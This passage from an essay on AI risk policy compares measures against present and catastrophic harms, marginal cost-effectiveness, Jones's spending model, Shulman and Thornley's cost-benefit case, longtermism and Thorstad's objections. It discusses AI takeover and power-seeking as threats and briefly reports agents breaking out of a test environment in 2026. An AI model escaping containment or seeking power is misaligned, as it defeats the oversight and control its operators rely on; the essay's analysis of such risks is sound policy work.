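Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, explain why better evidence is hard to get. If someone becomes isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have caused the isolation, or they may use it because they were already lonely. Averages can also hide differences between people. In a study of adolescents, social media use was associated with higher well-being for some, lower well-being for others and little or no difference for the rest. Li and colleagues also caution that a change in behaviour isn't necessarily a harm, since AI companions have been found to reduce loneliness for a time. Researchers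 need to say in advance what would count as harm, then follow the same people for long enough to detect it.

### Measures that serve both concerns

Some measures would help with present harms and also make a catastrophe less likely. Others do mainly one or the other.

| Measure | Present harms | Accumulation or gradual disempowerment | Sudden attack or takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of small incidents | Yes | Yes | Partly, by revealing near misses |
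| Manual backups in hospitals and power grids | Yes | Yes | Yes for attacks, less for a takeover |
| Quick appeals and compensation | Yes | Partly, by preserving trust | No |
| Taxes on AI use | Little so far | Possibly | No |
| Better protection against theft of models | Little | Little | Yes |

Incident reporting is the clearest example of a measure that addresses both present harms and the catastrophe they could add up to. Kasirzadeh wants monitoring that shows how incidents combine across different parts of society, but California's law covers only critical incidents. A more useful system would also accept minor incidents and record how long recovery took and which other services failed. These details would add a few lines to each report, and would help regulators fix today's faults even if no catastrophe was building up.

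Taxes on AI are harder to assess. *Position* (2026) proposes that governments pass a "token tax", a charge on AI use, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The paper overstates its case by saying that most citizens of oil-rich states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. A bigger problem is that a government funded by a token tax would depend on AI for its revenue, which is the condition that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Passing the tax early would help if the same law gave citizens a right to the proceeds that courts could enforce, but not if it only gave the government new income.

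A measure against one kind of catastrophe can make another more likely. Kasirzadeh suggests central, international control of the most advanced AI to prevent a decisive catastrophe, and a network of regulators in different sectors to watch for accumulating harms. A central authority that monitored everyone's computers for dangerous AI would also gain the surveillance powers that help destroy trust in the 2040 scenario. Monitoring only the few data centres large enough to train the most advanced models would carry much less of that risk but would miss dangerous systems that people run on smaller machines.

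## Deciding where the next unit of effort goes

A government deciding whether to fund incident reporting, data-centre monitoring or safer hospital software needs to know how much harm an extra dollar would prevent in each. An extra dollar can prevent more harm when spent on a modest risk than on an enormous one.

### The harm that the next dollar prevents

The value of a little more effort depends on how bad a risk is, how readily it responds to effort, and how much people already spend on it:

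$$\text{harm averted per extra dollar} = \frac{\text{expected harm} \times \text{tractability}}{\text{current spending}}$$

Tractability here is the percentage by which expected harm falls when spending rises by 1%. The formula divides by current spending because adding 1% to a small budget costs little. The table uses the invented country's harms and budgets, and the tractability figures are also invented.

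| | Dosing error | Blackout | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths over 20 years | 1,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Yearly spending | $0.5 million | $50 million | $40 million |
| Fall in expected deaths if spending rises by 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| Deaths prevented by an extra $10,000 a year | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Loss of control is 40 times as bad as the dosing error, but spending the next $10,000 on the dosing error prevents five times as many deaths as spending it on loss of control. This advantage shrinks as the dosing budget grows. If each 1% increase in spending cuts the remaining risk by 0.1%, the dosing budget should rise to about $2.2 million, and the next dollar should go to loss of control.

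Real figures for tractability are missing because the Delphi study did not collect them. Saeri and colleagues note that a catastrophic risk which nobody knows how to mitigate may call for a different response, such as restricting deployment or pausing frontier development. So low tractability for one kind of spending is not a reason to give up on a risk. The safety leaders who said where they wanted more resources did not estimate what those resources would achieve. Timing also matters, because money that arrives after the latest useful start may prevent very little.

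A funder also can't assume that businesses already cover the worst risks. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compared the AI risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge with the Delphi severity ratings and found no relationship. With the ratings for pragmatic mitigations, the rank correlation was −0.26 (95% interval −0.65 to 0.20), where 1 would mean that the two orders matched perfectly. Acknowledging a risk is different from spending money on it, but the result gives no sign that companies concentrate on the most severe risks.

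### What a 1% risk of death is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies to AI a method that governments use for road safety and pollution. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. This figure is based on what people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks of death, not on what they would accept in exchange for their lives. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year.

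The $100,000 per person is the value of removing the whole risk. A programme that removed a tenth of it would be worth $10,000 per person, and one that removed only a thousandth would be worth $100, which is still about $33 billion across the US population.

Jones built a model in which AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. People in the model care only about themselves. Under these assumptions, Jones calculates that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Changing one assumption at a time gives results ranging from 5.9% (if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk) to 29.5% (if people also value one future generation as large as today's population).

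The model's results also change with the effectiveness of spending:

| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | Optimal spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 50% (baseline) | 15.8% |
| 20% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 0 |

Optimal spending is lower if spending is very effective, because less money is needed, and zero if it is very ineffective, because even the first dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

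These percentages look much too high for the assumptions behind them. In the baseline case, each person would pay about $13,400 a year for ten years, or $134,000, to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $33,000. The March 2025 draft appears to count the cost of only one of the ten years. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar in the baseline case buys about $3 worth of safety. Counting all ten years would lower that to about 30 cents, so the best amount to spend would be zero.

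The $100,000 figure still holds despite this problem, but it can't justify a budget until somebody shows how much risk the money would remove. Measures that slow AI down would also delay any benefits it brings. In a 2024 paper, Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year, and found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced deaths from other causes.

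### Counting only people alive now

More optimistic assumptions about what spending can achieve make a strong case for it. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year US programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and AI safety research. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the average American's risk of dying in one over the next decade at about 1%.

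They project that the programme would cost less than $400 billion and reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of humanity, so the programme would save about 181,500 American lives on average.
2. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
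3. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, the highest rate the government recommends, reduces this to $646 billion.
4. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The programme therefore passes an ordinary cost-benefit test even if the test gives no weight to foreigners and future generations. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely, which would make the benefits over five times the cost.

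The weak point is the estimate that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The paper defends this figure by asking readers to imagine 1,000 worlds that fit what we know about ours, and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That may be reasonable, but it is a judgement. Jones's baseline assumptions imply that spending $400 billion, about 1.4% of a year's US GDP, would reduce AI risk by only about 0.005 points, a twentieth as much. The two papers use similar values for a life and differ mainly over how much the money would reduce the risk.

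AI accounts for at most about $10 billion of the programme, and most of the rest is for pandemics. The programme as a whole could therefore pass the test even if its AI component failed. But $10 billion would pay for itself, for Americans alive today, if it had about a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe.

### Counting everyone who might ever live

Longtermists think we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) go further in *The case for strong longtermism*, arguing that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions. Their benchmark for helping people now is a charity that distributes malaria bednets and saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

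"The Case for Strong Longtermism" assumes that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-targeted work would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That work would reduce the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one chance in 100,000. The paper multiplies this reduction by three estimates of how many people will ever live. The lowest assumes that humanity stays on Earth and survives about as long as a typical mammal species, while the highest allows for settling space and for conscious digital minds.

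| Lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100 | 10¹⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

AI work comes first in every column. But if only the eight billion people alive today counted, AI work would save about 0.008 lives per $100 under the same assumptions, a third of what bednets achieve. Its lead over bednets therefore depends on counting future people, at least when the chance of catastrophe is as low as 0.1%. If the chance were above about 0.3%, AI work would beat bednets counting only people alive today, ignoring those who would die of something else first. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%.

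All of this concerns the next dollar at present levels of spending. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) describe the standard longtermist case in those terms in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure their conclusion would hold if the world already spent 10% of its GDP on the long-term future. When they wrote, the only major foundation focused on AI risk was spending under $30 million a year on it.

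### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such calculations greatly overstate the value of preventing extinction. One mistake is to confuse the risk over all of history with the risk in one century. Bostrom claimed that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, assuming humanity could last another billion years. But for humanity to have even one chance in 100 million of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to be below about 1.6 in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%, roughly 100,000 times higher, so Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction would require making the world safer than anyone knows how to make it.

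Another mistake is to ignore what happens after the rescue. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, it will survive only four more centuries on average, so preventing one disaster saves far fewer than 10¹⁴ lives. At 1% per century, the average is 99 centuries. Thorstad applies this to a $250 billion biosecurity programme that other researchers had estimated would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. With a 20% background risk, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme reduces risk only in the present century, it rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best work on global health. (The third mistake is to assume that the population will stay large, when demographic models suggest that it may shrink.)

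*High risk, low reward* argues that, oddly, reducing any one danger is less valuable if the world is very dangerous. Longtermists can avoid this conclusion if risk is high now but will soon fall permanently, perhaps because well-controlled AI protects humanity from all other dangers. That could happen, but it is another forecast about centuries for which there is no evidence.

None of these corrections affects Shulman and Thornley's calculation for people alive today, which doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts, but a lower probability of AI catastrophe would. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges a common argument that AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Money is useful for most human goals too, but few people rob banks, because they also care about other things. This is a fair criticism of the step from "power is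 useful" to "AI will seize it at any cost". Thorstad's supporting evidence is weaker. A chatbot refused when asked to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, but systems don't always act on such principles, as when agents broke out of a test environment in 2026.

Thorstad mentions that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million for work on existential risk from AI. The field is less neglected than Greaves and MacAskill's spending figure suggests, so an additional dollar probably achieves less now than in 2021.

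### Where future people change the ranking

Giving weight to future people changes fewer decisions than their numbers suggest. Shulman and Thornley point out that AI safety research and better defences against pandemics pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and are also near the top of longtermists' lists. A government should therefore start with these whether it cares only about living citizens or equally about everyone who will ever live. Its choice between preventing a dosing error and preventing a temporary blackout would also be much the same in either case, as long as society would recover fully from both.

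They would disagree about four things:

- **Refuges.** A bunker from which survivors could rebuild civilisation saves very few people alive today but could save all future generations. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments pay for refuges only as far as citizens are willing. If Americans would give $5 a year each, that is $1.65 billion a year.
- **The total budget.** The longtermist government would continue spending long after the benefits to living people had fallen below the cost. Shulman and Thornley expect this extra money to achieve little, because the best projects would already have funding.
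- **Nuclear war against AI and pandemics.** Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that it permanently ruins humanity's prospects at 0.1%. Preventing it is therefore a higher priority for people alive now than for the far future.
- **Long shots and cheap alternatives.** If the chance of an AI catastrophe is very small, or money does little to reduce it, bednets win for people alive today and AI work may still win for the far future.

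People who see no harm in a life that never begins could still worry about a permanent dictatorship or an AI takeover, because Greaves and MacAskill expect many people to live afterwards, and those lives could be better or worse. Discounting is more damaging to the longtermist case. If a life counts for 1% less each year, a life 1,000 years from now counts for about 1/23,000 as much as a life today. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount rate defeats their argument, though most moral philosophers reject discounting people's welfare just because they live later.

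### Long shots, guesses and debts

Some critics object to multiplying an outcome's value by its probability. Suppose a government can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The long shot saves a million people on average, but almost certainly the 1,000 people will die and nobody will be saved. If expected value always decides, someone can justify neglecting any present harm by describing a large enough future. Greaves and MacAskill consider this objection one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

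They reply that refusing long shots also leads to trouble. Imagine a series of swaps, each of which slightly lowers the chance of success and hugely raises the number of people saved. Someone who accepts every swap ends up with the long shot, while someone who refuses one must hold that no number of extra lives could make up for that slight fall in probability. Both positions are uncomfortable, and philosophers haven't settled the matter.

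Tiny probabilities are less of a problem for governments than for individual donors. Greaves and MacAskill think spending $1 billion would give one chance in 100,000 of preventing a catastrophe. That is ten times the risk of dying on a 500-mile drive, which people wear seat belts to reduce. A donor who gives $10,000 might have one chance in ten billion of preventing a catastrophe.

A more practical worry is that the numbers are guesses. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that if the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.001% and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that risk, then even with 10¹⁴ future people, $100 would save 0.001 lives instead of 100, and spending it on bednets would save more. They call those figures unreasonable but admit that this judgment is contentious, and no data could currently settle it. Panels disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe, and there is even less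 evidence about how far money reduces it.

Part of the case for prevention doesn't depend on such guesses. Shulman and Thornley note that pandemics as bad as COVID-19 occur about once a century, and that one estimate puts COVID-19's cost to the United States at $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost. Analysts also have records of AI-enabled fraud and cyberattacks, but none of an AI takeover. Funding work only on risks with a record would mean ignoring every unprecedented disaster. A better response is to rank the options under several sets of assumptions, prefer those that do well under most of them, and pay for research that would narrow the range of assumptions.

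Expected value also ignores who suffers and why. A government whose faulty AI system wrongly stopped payments to 2,000 disabled people owes them that money, even if the same sum would prevent more harm in a biosecurity laboratory. Thorstad lists such duties of repair among the reasons for resisting longtermism. Some philosophers also deny that tiny benefits to a vast number of people can outweigh a grave harm to one. Greaves and MacAskill answer that people can have a duty to vote or to cut their carbon emissions even though everyone else gains almost nothing individually. They concede that none of their examples involves leaving identified people to die. These objections to expected value are convincing for debts, which a government should pay before it ranks anything. They are less convincing as a rule for the rest of the budget, because the future victims of a pandemic will be as real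 as today's patients, even though nobody can name them yet.

### Spreading effort over several risks

A funder who doubts its estimates can divide the money between projects instead of giving it all to the one that looks best. Suppose a foundation has $10 million and estimates that project A prevents 40 deaths per $1 million and project B prevents 10. By those estimates, funding only A prevents 400 deaths, while an even split prevents 250, which is 150 fewer.

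If the foundation has no idea which project is better, funding either one prevents 250 deaths on average. Splitting the money guarantees 250, which removes the risk of preventing only 100 without lowering the average. If the foundation is 80% sure that A is better, funding only A prevents 340 deaths on average (0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 100), 90 more than splitting would. Whether the safety of splitting justifies preventing 90 fewer deaths on average depends on how bad it would be to have backed the wrong project.

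Spreading effort across risks can also prevent more harm on average, because the second project on a risk often achieves less than the first. Shulman and Thornley give the example of an engineered pathogen with a 10% chance of escaping and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of escape, and early detection would halve the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but whichever comes second removes only a quarter of a point. The money for the second measure might do more good against a different risk.

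Some work, however, needs a minimum scale to be useful. Completing half of a security overhaul may leave a company's models as easy to steal as before, and assigning one specialist to each of ten risks may accomplish nothing on any of them. Greaves and MacAskill think diminishing returns are more common, but a funder has to check whether each project has them.

Whether to split spending also depends on the size of the budget. A donor with $10,000 hardly changes the returns on any project, so dividing the gift usually means giving part of it to a less promising one. A government with billions to spend will use up the best opportunities to reduce its first-choice risk, and should then move on to the next risk.
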